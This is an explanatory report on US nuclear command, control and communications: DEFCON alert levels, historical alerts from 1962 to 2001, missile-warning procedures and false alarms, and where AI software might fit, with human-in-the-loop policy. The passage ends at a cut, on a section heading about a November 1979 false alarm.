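# AI and alert levels in US nuclear command and control

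## How US nuclear forces are commanded

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, equipment and procedures through which a US president receives warning of an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and gets an order to the forces that hold them. The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the military services and commands. Most of the design dates from the Cold War. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, date the last significant upgrade to the 1980s. The Pentagon is now replacing many of the parts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the combined cost of sustaining and modernizing NC3 at $154 billion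 for 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

### The five functions

The Pentagon's reference work on the nuclear arsenal, the *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, has a chapter on command titled *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The chapter gives nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) five functions, which are roughly the same as those of a fire service.

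- Situation monitoring is keeping watch. Staff collect and assess information on friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders and intelligence.
- Planning is working out responses before anyone needs them, and revising them when circumstances change.
- Decision-making is the emergency call: the assessment, advice and consultation that come before an order.
- Force direction is dispatch. It covers orders to use weapons and orders to stop, and it has to keep anyone else from issuing either.
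- Force management is the upkeep that goes on every day: assigning and training crews, maintaining weapons and placing both where an order can reach them.

Cortino and Murphy warn that the five will blur together in a crisis, when the same few people are reconciling conflicting reports with little time.

Planning for a nuclear strike starts years in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are meant to achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then match weapons to targets, while lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) keeps the resulting strike options current. From its headquarters in Nebraska, it also plans and directs nuclear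 operations, and it has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018. The guidance may change soon. In August 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, announced a review concerning the USSTRATCOM commander's responsibilities and the defense secretary's authorities (Breaking Defense, 2026), but he announced no change of policy.

### Always and never

Insiders call the design requirement the "always/never rule". A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses the more formal terms "positive control" for the first requirement and "negative control" for the second.

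On the "never" side, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. On the "always" side, the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a released military instruction that quantifies the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon.

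Features that prevent a wrongful launch can also block a lawful one. Five underground crews share control of a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, the US land-based missile, and Knight-Boyle reports that launch commands from two of the five are enough to fire them. Requiring all five would make a wrongful launch harder, but it would also let one dead or disconnected crew block a lawful order. Similarly, a code lock that stops a thief also stops a legitimate crew whose code never arrives. Some safety features avoid this trade-off, such as explosives that resist fire and shock, which add weight and take up space but do not delay an order. Where the trade-off remains, a Department of Defense directive requires officials to weigh safety, security and control together.

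Locks, codes and paired keys guard against accidents and against people acting without authority, but not against a genuine presidential order based on a false warning. This limit to what "never" covers matters a great deal for AI. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, but finds that preventing nuclear use caused by miscalculation depends on people and their judgment.

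### One order, from sensor to launch crew

If Russia launches missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to USSTRATCOM, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses whether North America is under attack. Radars detect the missiles later in flight, which gives NORAD a second source of data based on a different physical principle. Staff speak to the sensor sites to confirm what their displays show, and NORAD's commander judges whether the warning is valid.

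That judgment reaches the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on an emergency conference call, part of a scripted, escalating series called threat conferences. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after subtracting the time needed to detect the attack and launch a response.

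A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these, ask USSTRATCOM to prepare another if time permits, or wait. Dumbacher stresses in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that policy allows a president to ride out an attack and respond with the forces that survive.

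To give an order, the president authenticates it by reading a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves to the command center that the speaker is the president, and doesn't unlock any weapons. The command center then converts the order into an emergency action message, an encrypted text that Knight-Boyle says is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The center could send it within about a minute by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines.

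Crews take sealed authenticators from locked safes and compare them with the codes in the message. A match confirms that the order came from the proper authority, but not why it was given. Each Minuteman crew has two officers, who must turn their keys together, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Bruce Blair, a specialist in US command and control quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), put the time from order to firing at two minutes for Minuteman missiles and 15 for submarines.

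The paired officers reflect the two-person rule, which applies throughout the system, although no equivalent rule binds the president. In its strict form, the rule requires at least two screened and qualified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Designers have sometimes built the rule into the hardware. On the Titan II, a retired land-based missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

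### Who decides what

NORAD's commander uses sensor data and intelligence to decide what a warning means for North America. The USSTRATCOM commander validates missile warning for other regions and assesses possible attacks on US and allied satellites. The USSTRATCOM commander also briefs the president on strike options and directs the forces once an order is given, but neither commander can order a launch.

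Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Some texts are inconsistent about who holds launch authority. Hays at one point jointly gives the president and the defense secretary ultimate legal authority, under the retired label "National Command Authority", but elsewhere calls the president the sole authority, as the Congressional Research Service does.

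Officers must refuse an illegal order, but how much protection that offers depends on the situation. Robert Kehler, a former USSTRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly in peacetime, the command center would ask what was going on and bring in advisers. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. If missiles appeared to be on the way, there would be little time for any of this, and the launch crews would have no information on which to question the order.

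### Three kinds of delivery force

The order can go to land-based missiles, submarines or bombers, together called the triad. The differences between them affect how much a president loses by waiting.

| Force | Speed | Survivability | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles (ICBMs) | Fire about two minutes after the order | Fixed silos that an attacker can target | None after launch |
| Ballistic missile submarines | Fire about 15 minutes after the order | Best of the three while hidden at sea, but hardest to reach with a message | None after launch |
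| Bombers | Need hours to reach distant targets | Vulnerable on the ground; crews can take off early | Possible until crews release their weapons |

Submarines and dispersed bombers are the reason a president can afford to delay. The silos are the main source of pressure not to.

### Kinds of AI, and where the human stands

Automation in this system is older than most of its equipment. Hays traces it to the air-defense computers of the 1950s, which processed radar data, and to the warning satellites of the 1970s, which automatically separated missile plumes from background heat. "AI in nuclear command" can therefore mean very different things. The differences are easier to see by following one hypothetical input, a hot spot that a satellite has just reported, through four kinds of software.

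Rule-based automation applies instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising a flag if the spot stays brighter than a set level for a set time. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, place existing missile warning largely in this category, with human operators validating the result. They also note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can verify.

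Developers train a machine-learning classifier on past examples instead of writing rules for what a launch looks like. The classifier returns a category with a score, such as "launch, 0.97". It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to specify, but it can also give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data, which includes no real nuclear attacks.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, generates text. Given the satellite report and a stack of intelligence, it could summarize them or recommend a response, but its writing may read just as well when the content is wrong. An agent takes a series of actions toward a goal. It might request radar data, search a database and send out an alert without a person approving each step. Many current agents are built around a language model.

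The human's role in a system does not depend on the kind of software. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act without a person's approval, so an alert goes out only if an officer decides to send it. With a human on the loop, the alert goes out unless the officer stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Even a crude rule-based system can run with no human in the loop, and a very advanced agent can be limited to giving advice.

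US policy is to keep a human in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, applied this to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. The Trump administration restated the commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

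These commitments rule out a machine that launches on its own, but they cover advice from machines much less. On an ordinary reading, an officer who approves a machine-written assessment after glancing at it for a few seconds is still in the loop. Dumbacher, who worked in government on a similar 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, thinks the key AI risk is inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system.

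### What is classified

The president's guidance on using nuclear weapons is secret, although the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified description of it. Hays lists other gaps in the public record: the rules for certifying NC3 systems, official information about DEFCON (the military's readiness scale), the details of modern weapon locks, and the procedures for an airborne commander to direct nuclear operations if the ground centers fail. The US government is also deliberately vague about whether its plans favor launching on warning or waiting for detonations.

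Accounts of the launch sequence are based on official summaries, released documents and the recollections of former insiders, and they do not always agree. For example, Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4B command aircraft is always in the air. According to the Pentagon handbook they cite, one is always ready to take off within minutes. The handbook is the safer source on this point, though the edition dates from 2020.

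## What DEFCON and other alert levels change

The launch sequence starts from the forces' current state of readiness. On an ordinary day, some weapons could launch within minutes, while others are in maintenance or have no crew nearby. In a crisis, commanders can make most of the force ready to launch within minutes. If a false warning arrives then, more weapons are ready and more people already expect an attack.

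The best-known measure of readiness is the defense readiness condition, or DEFCON. It runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness. Today's procedures are secret, so nearly all the detail below comes from Cold War documents and may no longer apply.

### Who sets the level

Before 1959, readiness conditions varied from one US command to the next. NORAD's declassified history of late 1959 records the fear that these differences could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a uniform scale in August 1959, and it took effect on November 1. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the change to communication mix-ups during Top Hand, a joint air-defense exercise.

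NORAD could not simply adopt the scale, because it also answered to Canada. For the time being it kept its own regulation and translated its conditions into DEFCON numbers for the Joint Chiefs. A separate agreement that October required the military chiefs of both countries to consult their political leaders and agree before NORAD raised its readiness during periods of international tension with overriding political stakes.

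According to The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), the president, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs set the level together with the combatant commanders, the officers who run the major US commands. In practice, the decision has not always involved all of them. The system was first used in May 1960, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, report that Defense Secretary Thomas Gates raised the level from 4 to 3 as a "prudent" move. In 1973 a group of advisers made the decision without the president. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen limited-area alerts since 1959, and commanders imposed some of these on individual units.

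Different commands can be at different DEFCON levels at the same time, so the phrase "the United States is at DEFCON 3" means little without the name of a command. Levels differ because high readiness is expensive and a threat in one region may not concern forces in another. During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was at DEFCON 2 while most other commands were at DEFCON 3.

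### What SAC did at each level in 1964

The fullest public account of the levels is a September 1964 checklist from the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing, a SAC unit in Kansas that flew electronic-intelligence aircraft and operated Atlas missiles. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, released the checklist with an accompanying text, *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019), which explains what the wing and the rest of SAC would have done at each level. The table adds the code names that staff use for each level in exercises, so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real change.

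| Level and exercise name | Bombers and crews | Missiles | Staffs and command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness | Normal peacetime readiness | Normal peacetime readiness |
| 4, Double Take | SAC's usual level for many years, with greater preparedness for a further rise | As for bombers | More intelligence work and tighter security |
| 3, Round House | Aircraft stay within four hours of base | Crews work around the clock to ready missiles that are not on alert | Battle staffs assemble and prepare dispersal plans; airborne command posts and radio relay aircraft take off |
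| 2, Fast Pace | Most flying stops so that crews can ready every bomber; crews study their routes and targets | The whole force goes on high alert; only crews remain at control sites | Personnel return from leave; missile units stop nonessential communications |
| 1, Cocked Pistol | Crews start their engines, receive word of the change, shut down and wait on board | Crews sit at their launch consoles; launch generators start | Commanders keep the force ready for as long as necessary |

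The biggest change was from DEFCON 3 to DEFCON 2. At DEFCON 3 most of the work was preparation, while DEFCON 2 called for the "immediate generation" of the whole force, which meant bringing every available bomber and missile to readiness. SAC also took temporary control of test missiles in California and Florida that could carry nuclear warheads. At another level, DEFCON 1M, crews counted their missiles down to the last point where they could still hold. That step suited the liquid-fueled missiles of the time, which needed a long countdown, but it would make little difference to the solid-fueled Minuteman.

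The checklist does not cover submarines, which belonged to the Navy. The guide *DEFCON Levels* quotes a 1984 newspaper column in which Roger Molander, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, described DEFCON 2 as having "subs at sea". This is thin evidence, but sending submarines to sea would make sense because they are safest there.

### Day-to-day alert, DEFCON changes and precautions

Day-to-day alert, one of three things people often call "alert", is the readiness that part of the force keeps at all times. Strategic Air Command (SAC) began it in October 1957 because a surprise attack could otherwise have destroyed its bombers on the ground. Loaded aircraft stood near the runways with crews who could take off within 15 minutes. SAC's official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991) gives the share of bombers and tankers on ground alert as 11 percent in 1957, 20 percent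 in 1959 and one-third in 1960. President Kennedy then raised the target to one-half, which SAC reached in July 1961. None of these increases required a change of DEFCON. The bombers, their tankers and the older Minuteman II missiles came off day-to-day alert on September 28, 1991, as the Cold War ended.

A DEFCON change ordered in a crisis adds to the forces on day-to-day alert by turning other forces into generated forces. This takes hours or days because people have to load weapons, finish repairs and travel to their posts. The decision to change DEFCON usually follows political events, such as an ultimatum or a troop movement.

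Officers can take precautionary steps much more quickly, within minutes of a warning. In the early 1960s, SAC lost contact with NORAD and with a warning radar at Thule in Greenland. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC alerted all its US bases, and B-52 crews started their engines with instructions not to take off without further orders. The crew of a bomber already flying near Thule contacted the radar station by radio and reported that there had been no attack. An overheated motor at a single relay station had cut all the lines.

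*DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a list of nuclear alerts and close calls, includes several other cases outside the DEFCON scale. When a gunman shot President Reagan on March 30, 1981, the defense secretary had SAC crews wait closer to their aircraft, apparently without changing the DEFCON level. Some of the most dangerous incidents, including the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, developed too quickly for a DEFCON decision to matter.

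The US can also deliberately raise nuclear readiness without changing the DEFCON level. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert to make Moscow press North Vietnam for concessions. A declassified plan published by the National Security Archive, apparently for this alert, called for the highest readiness "consistent with no change in DEFCON". Forces were to hold that posture until US intelligence saw signs that the Soviets had noticed.

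### Why a DEFCON level is not a launch order

No DEFCON level authorizes anyone to launch a nuclear weapon. Even at DEFCON 1, bomber crews in 1964 sat in parked aircraft with their engines off.

SAC used "Blue Dot" messages to announce changes of DEFCON and other preparations, and separate "Red Dot" messages to send forces to war in stages. A Red Dot 1 message launched the bombers on daily alert, but only as far as a "positive control" point, where they circled. They could go on to their targets only after a Red Dot 4 message, which also launched the missiles. In a surprise attack, commanders could send Red Dot 4 at once.

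The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979), released with heavy redactions, show the same separation. They provide for one kind of conference call on alert conditions and others on threat assessment and missile attack, and they cover nuclear execution messages in a separate chapter. Orders to carry out the nuclear war plan had to come from the president and the defense secretary, or their successors, through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

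Early in the Cold War, presidents gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets out one such arrangement and justifies it by the risk that an attack would disrupt communications. The permission therefore depended on an attack, not on a DEFCON level. Today, as Hays notes, only the president has the authority to order nuclear use.

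Readiness levels sometimes changed where armed aircraft could fly. Under rules adopted in 1959, fighters with nuclear air-to-air rockets could fly in Alaska at NORAD's "increased readiness", which corresponded to DEFCON 3 and 2. At the next higher condition, equivalent to DEFCON 1, US fighters could carry the same rockets into Canadian airspace.

The DEFCON level can also change after an attack has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* lists two "emergency conditions" above the five DEFCONs, for a national response to missiles already in flight. If one of these takes effect, other forces automatically go to DEFCON 1.

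### Cuba, 1962

On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. SAC went to DEFCON 3 that day and to DEFCON 2 soon afterwards, the only time it is publicly known to have reached that level. Accounts differ on when it moved to DEFCON 2. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* places the move within hours of Kennedy's speech. Burr's later collection, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), cites a memorandum from the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, that documents the decision on October 24. That is the safer date because the memorandum was written during the crisis.

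By October 24, SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets. Most of the bombers waited on the ground, but 65 were in the air at any time, carrying nuclear weapons. SAC canceled leave, recalled personnel and scattered its medium-range B-47 bombers to other airfields. SAC's official history lists about 200 operational missiles, including the first Minuteman, which a wing in Montana put on alert on October 27. The higher figure probably includes missiles readied after October 24.

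Moscow also raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, though not as far as Washington did. Burr and Kimball argue that neither leader wanted war, and that fear of accidents and miscalculation pushed both toward a settlement. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan documents mistakes by US personnel during the crisis that could have led American leaders to believe a Soviet attack had begun.

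### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By late October Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army, and on October 24 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Washington that Moscow might send troops on its own to enforce a ceasefire. US intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. That night Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a small group of officials ordered US forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Nixon, who was drunk according to Burr and Kimball, took no part in the decision.

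The alert changed the missile force less than "worldwide nuclear alert" suggests. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 percent of US land-based missiles were on high alert during the episode, but Minuteman crews kept most of theirs ready on any normal day. Bruce Blair, the command-and-control specialist, was then a missile officer on duty in an underground launch center in Montana. He told Smithsonian magazine that he and his fellow officer checked the message with the other crews in the squadron and made sure the blast doors were closed. They then unlocked their safes and laid the launch keys and authentication cards on the console, where they stayed through shift changes. This saved a little time and, in Blair's words, "puts you in the right frame of mind".

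The order had a greater effect on bombers. Crews on Guam loaded additional B-52s with nuclear weapons and stayed near the aircraft. The order made little immediate difference in the Mediterranean, because American and Soviet warships there were already following each other at close range.

The Soviet Union did not send troops to Egypt. Smithsonian magazine presents the alert as a dramatic gesture meant to prevent such a deployment. Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's statement a bluff and the US response an overreaction. If they are right about the bluff, there was no deployment for the alert to deter. They also report that the Soviet leaders were disconcerted but did not respond with an alert of their own.

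### Korea, 1976

The 1976 alert covered a single region. On August 18, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, after a work party arrived to trim a tree that blocked the view between guard posts. The Ford White House ordered US forces in Korea to go from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3.

The change supported a specific plan to go back and cut down the tree, backed by an overwhelming force. B-52s came from Guam, F-111 bombers from Idaho and F-4 fighters from as far away as Florida, and the aircraft carrier *Midway* stood by. Hundreds of trucks moved artillery and ammunition to bunkers near the border. Commanders also switched air-defense missiles to ground targets so they could destroy North Korean radars.

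The crisis was mostly over by the morning of August 21. North Korean soldiers watched the second work party without attacking it. Jerome Martin, an Air Force historian, told Smithsonian magazine that the alert did the two things planners expect of a DEFCON change, readying the forces that might have to fight and signaling American intent. The operation could still have gone badly. When a soldier asked what would happen to one infantry company if the North Koreans opened fire, the briefing officer drew an X through the unit's name.

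### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from November 7 to 11, 1983, involved no real change of US DEFCON. Headquarters staff practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war. The exercise ended Autumn Forge, a months-long series of maneuvers in which the United States flew 19,000 troops to Europe. Relations with Moscow were already very poor. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned an American envoy that "miscalculation" could lead to nuclear war.

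How much the exercise alarmed Moscow is still disputed. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) collects documents on both sides of the dispute. Much of the evidence for real fear comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for Britain. He reported that Moscow had wrongly told its intelligence stations that US forces in Europe were mobilizing. Since 1981 those stations had been part of Operation RYaN, a huge effort to spot preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. A Czechoslovak officer who worked on RYaN partly supported Gordievsky's account. CIA historian Benjamin Fischer adds that air bases in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise.

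However, Fischer found nothing from the Kremlin itself to confirm a fear of imminent war, and senior Soviet figures later said they had never heard of Able Archer. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the episode, argued that the agency knew Soviet war preparations well enough to tell real ones from staged ones. Some officials suspected Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger to keep new US missiles out of Western Europe.

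The denials are weaker than they look because Soviet analysts knew the exercise as part of Autumn Forge and had little reason to recognize its NATO name, Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later headed the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among the exercises that had worried him most. Jones concludes that the fear was partly genuine and partly propaganda. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official at the time, similarly concluded that the Soviets may not have expected an attack that month but did think the situation was very dangerous. This seems the best reading of the 2013 collection, which has much better evidence of alarm inside Soviet intelligence than of any belief among the leaders that war was about to start.

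### The supposed DEFCON 2 of 1991

Some popular accounts say, on weak evidence, that US forces went to DEFCON 2 at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991. Smithsonian magazine reports that the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2. Levels can vary by unit, so that may well be true of the ship, or of forces in the region.

It does not show that nuclear forces went to DEFCON 2. The magazine lists only four major worldwide or near-worldwide increases in alert level, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001. Burr and Kimball likewise call the 1973 increase the last major one before September 11, 2001.

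### What raising the alert level buys

The strongest argument for raising the alert level in a crisis is that it helps nuclear forces survive an attack. Bombers parked at a few bases could all be lost in one strike, and so could submarines in port. An alert disperses the bombers and sends the submarines to sea, which makes it easier for a president to wait. Land-based missiles gain much less because their silos can't move, though an alert makes their crews slightly faster and gets missiles out of maintenance.

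Alerts can also signal resolve, but their record is mixed. The signal worked most clearly in Korea, probably because the forces had an obvious and limited purpose. It failed most clearly in 1969, when SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch and the Soviets still did nothing to help Nixon in Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible because there was no crisis between the two countries at the time.

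Official guidance may also have conflicted with the use of alerts as signals. The *Encyclopedia of WW3* is an enthusiasts' website that lists a 1981 Joint Chiefs document among its sources. Its definitions of DEFCON 4 and 3 rule out any measures "that could be considered provocative". If the wording is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's decision in 1973 to choose DEFCON 3 because he wanted Moscow to notice it.

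### What it costs

Moving more weapons increases the chance of an accident. SAC began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air as a precaution against surprise attack, and the program ended after one of them crashed near Thule in January 1968.

Crews also get tired. Ed MacNeil, a bomber pilot in New Hampshire during the 1973 alert, recalled getting less than two hours of sleep in 36 hours. This was partly because a security rule required two officers to be present with each folder of war orders until the bomber was formally on alert. MacNeil's aircraft had a crew of two, so neither man could sleep or go to the bathroom alone. The crew might next have had to fly to another airfield in bad weather, in an aircraft heavier than any MacNeil had flown.

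Leaders cannot be sure that forces will carry out an alert as intended. Sagan has studied this problem since at least 1985, when he published *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*. He and the historian Jeremi Suri later used declassified records to examine the 1969 alert in detail. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, they found that officials fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored others and often obeyed only in part. Military commanders carried out some orders more vigorously than necessary, in ways that suited their own organizations. Force movements therefore partly reflected the habits of the US military, which would have made it harder for an adversary to infer the president's intentions from them.

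A DEFCON change also brings a package of measures, some of which may be unrelated to the problem. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, officials ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide. According to Blair, they knew it was poorly suited to hijacked airliners but saw it as the fastest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, although no state was threatening a nuclear attack.

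Finally, alerts tend to outlast the crises that caused them. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba on October 28, 1962, but SAC stayed on high alert for more than three weeks afterwards. SAC's official history puts the return to normal on November 20, and Burr puts it on November 24. In 1973 SAC was back to normal within two days. Most US forces in Europe took until October 31, and the fleet in the Mediterranean, which had been closest to the Soviet forces, did not stand down until November 17.

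## How a sensor reading becomes a missile warning

Unlike most DEFCON changes, a missile warning starts with a sensor reading, and it can reach the president in under ten minutes. Most of what is publicly known about the steps in between comes from investigations of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and from a 2011 USSTRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form. Newer procedures may have replaced some of these steps.

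### Detecting a launch

Computers compare the heat that infrared satellites detect with the signatures of earlier launches. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), coastal radars called Pave Paws would then detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect land-based missiles several minutes later.

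The layout had changed little by 2011. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, and a newer generation of infrared satellites alongside the old one.

Operators pick a possible launch out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, work out whether its location and direction make it a threat, and notify the command centers by computer or voice. A more sensitive system misses fewer launches but produces more false reports. According to USSTRATCOM's instruction, operators can adjust this balance but can never eliminate false reports.

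Commanders in a war zone may have only a few minutes before a short-range missile lands, so they accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Warnings of an attack on North America, however, are supposed to be unambiguous. Both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, and Hayes points out that a fault in these could affect both. At the stations that warn forces overseas, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis or war, when a false report would do the most harm, the site commander may reduce this to one, removing a safeguard against accidental reports.

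### NORAD's confidence

In 1980 four command posts handled missile warning: those of NORAD and SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on the results. Duty officers at the other three posts could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against data they received directly, but they depended on NORAD for the northern radars' findings.

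When a sensor reports a launch, NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites while the Pentagon center opens a conference call, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. NORAD then states how confident it is that the threat is real.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian missile attack. Satellites detect the launch after about a minute. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and USSTRATCOM must report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. If confidence is medium or high, the president gets a call between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the USSTRATCOM commander briefs the president on strike options by the tenth. The northern radars detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so the president could be briefed on strike options before any of those radars has confirmed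 the attack.

### The three conferences

Calls between the command posts escalate through three stages. The table lists the stages as of 1980, with Hart and Goldwater's counts for January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Purpose | Who takes part | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Evaluate a sensor reading | Duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
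| Threat assessment | Determine the nature of a possible threat and begin protecting forces | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | Respond to a threat that persists | All senior personnel, including the president | None |

That is about seven conferences a day. The routine ones followed real physical events that sensors had detected, or changes to the sensors. NORAD officials told the senators that computers and communications equipment also generated false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such failures before June 1980. The senators found that no one had ever convened a missile attack conference.

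According to a 1985 thesis cited by Hayes, routine conferences more than doubled from the late 1970s and calls about possible threats increased fourfold, but only six events in the thesis's data led to a threat assessment conference. No comparable figures are public today. At least the names of the conferences have changed, since the 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

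Several precautions can begin before the president joins a call. In 1980 SAC had bomber crews start their engines even when officers knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. NORAD could launch fighters. The crews of airborne command posts also prepared for takeoff in response to a threat assessment conference. None of these steps sent a weapon toward a target. Bombers left day-to-day alert in 1991, so far fewer crews would now be ready to start their engines if a false warning came on an ordinary day.

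### What a second kind of sensor protects against

US warning relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat, and natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble a rocket plume. Radars detect objects, so their false alarms have different causes. On October 5, 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Infrared warning satellites, which the United States did not yet have, would have shown no launches, because a rising moon does not look like a missile's exhaust.

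This protection works best when a single sensor is wrong. It helps less when both sensors correctly detect a real missile but people misjudge where it is going. It also fails when the error arises later, in the computers that combine and distribute the sensor data, because a fault there can put the same false attack on every screen. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to take on the merging of sensor data, which would place it at this stage. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 include examples of all these problems.

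### Mount Hebo, October 1979

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call from the Pentagon's command center. The caller said a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering what to do with the "four or five minutes" that remained.

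The report came from an old radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, and it led to a threat assessment conference. Two days later, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still undetermined and might never become clear. Investigators had found no malfunction. A Soviet space object falling out of orbit now seemed less likely than before, and the radar's software should have been able to recognize one. A year later, Hart and Goldwater still attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of a low orbit. They may have had better evidence, but they did not describe it.

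### Test data on live screens, November 9, 1979

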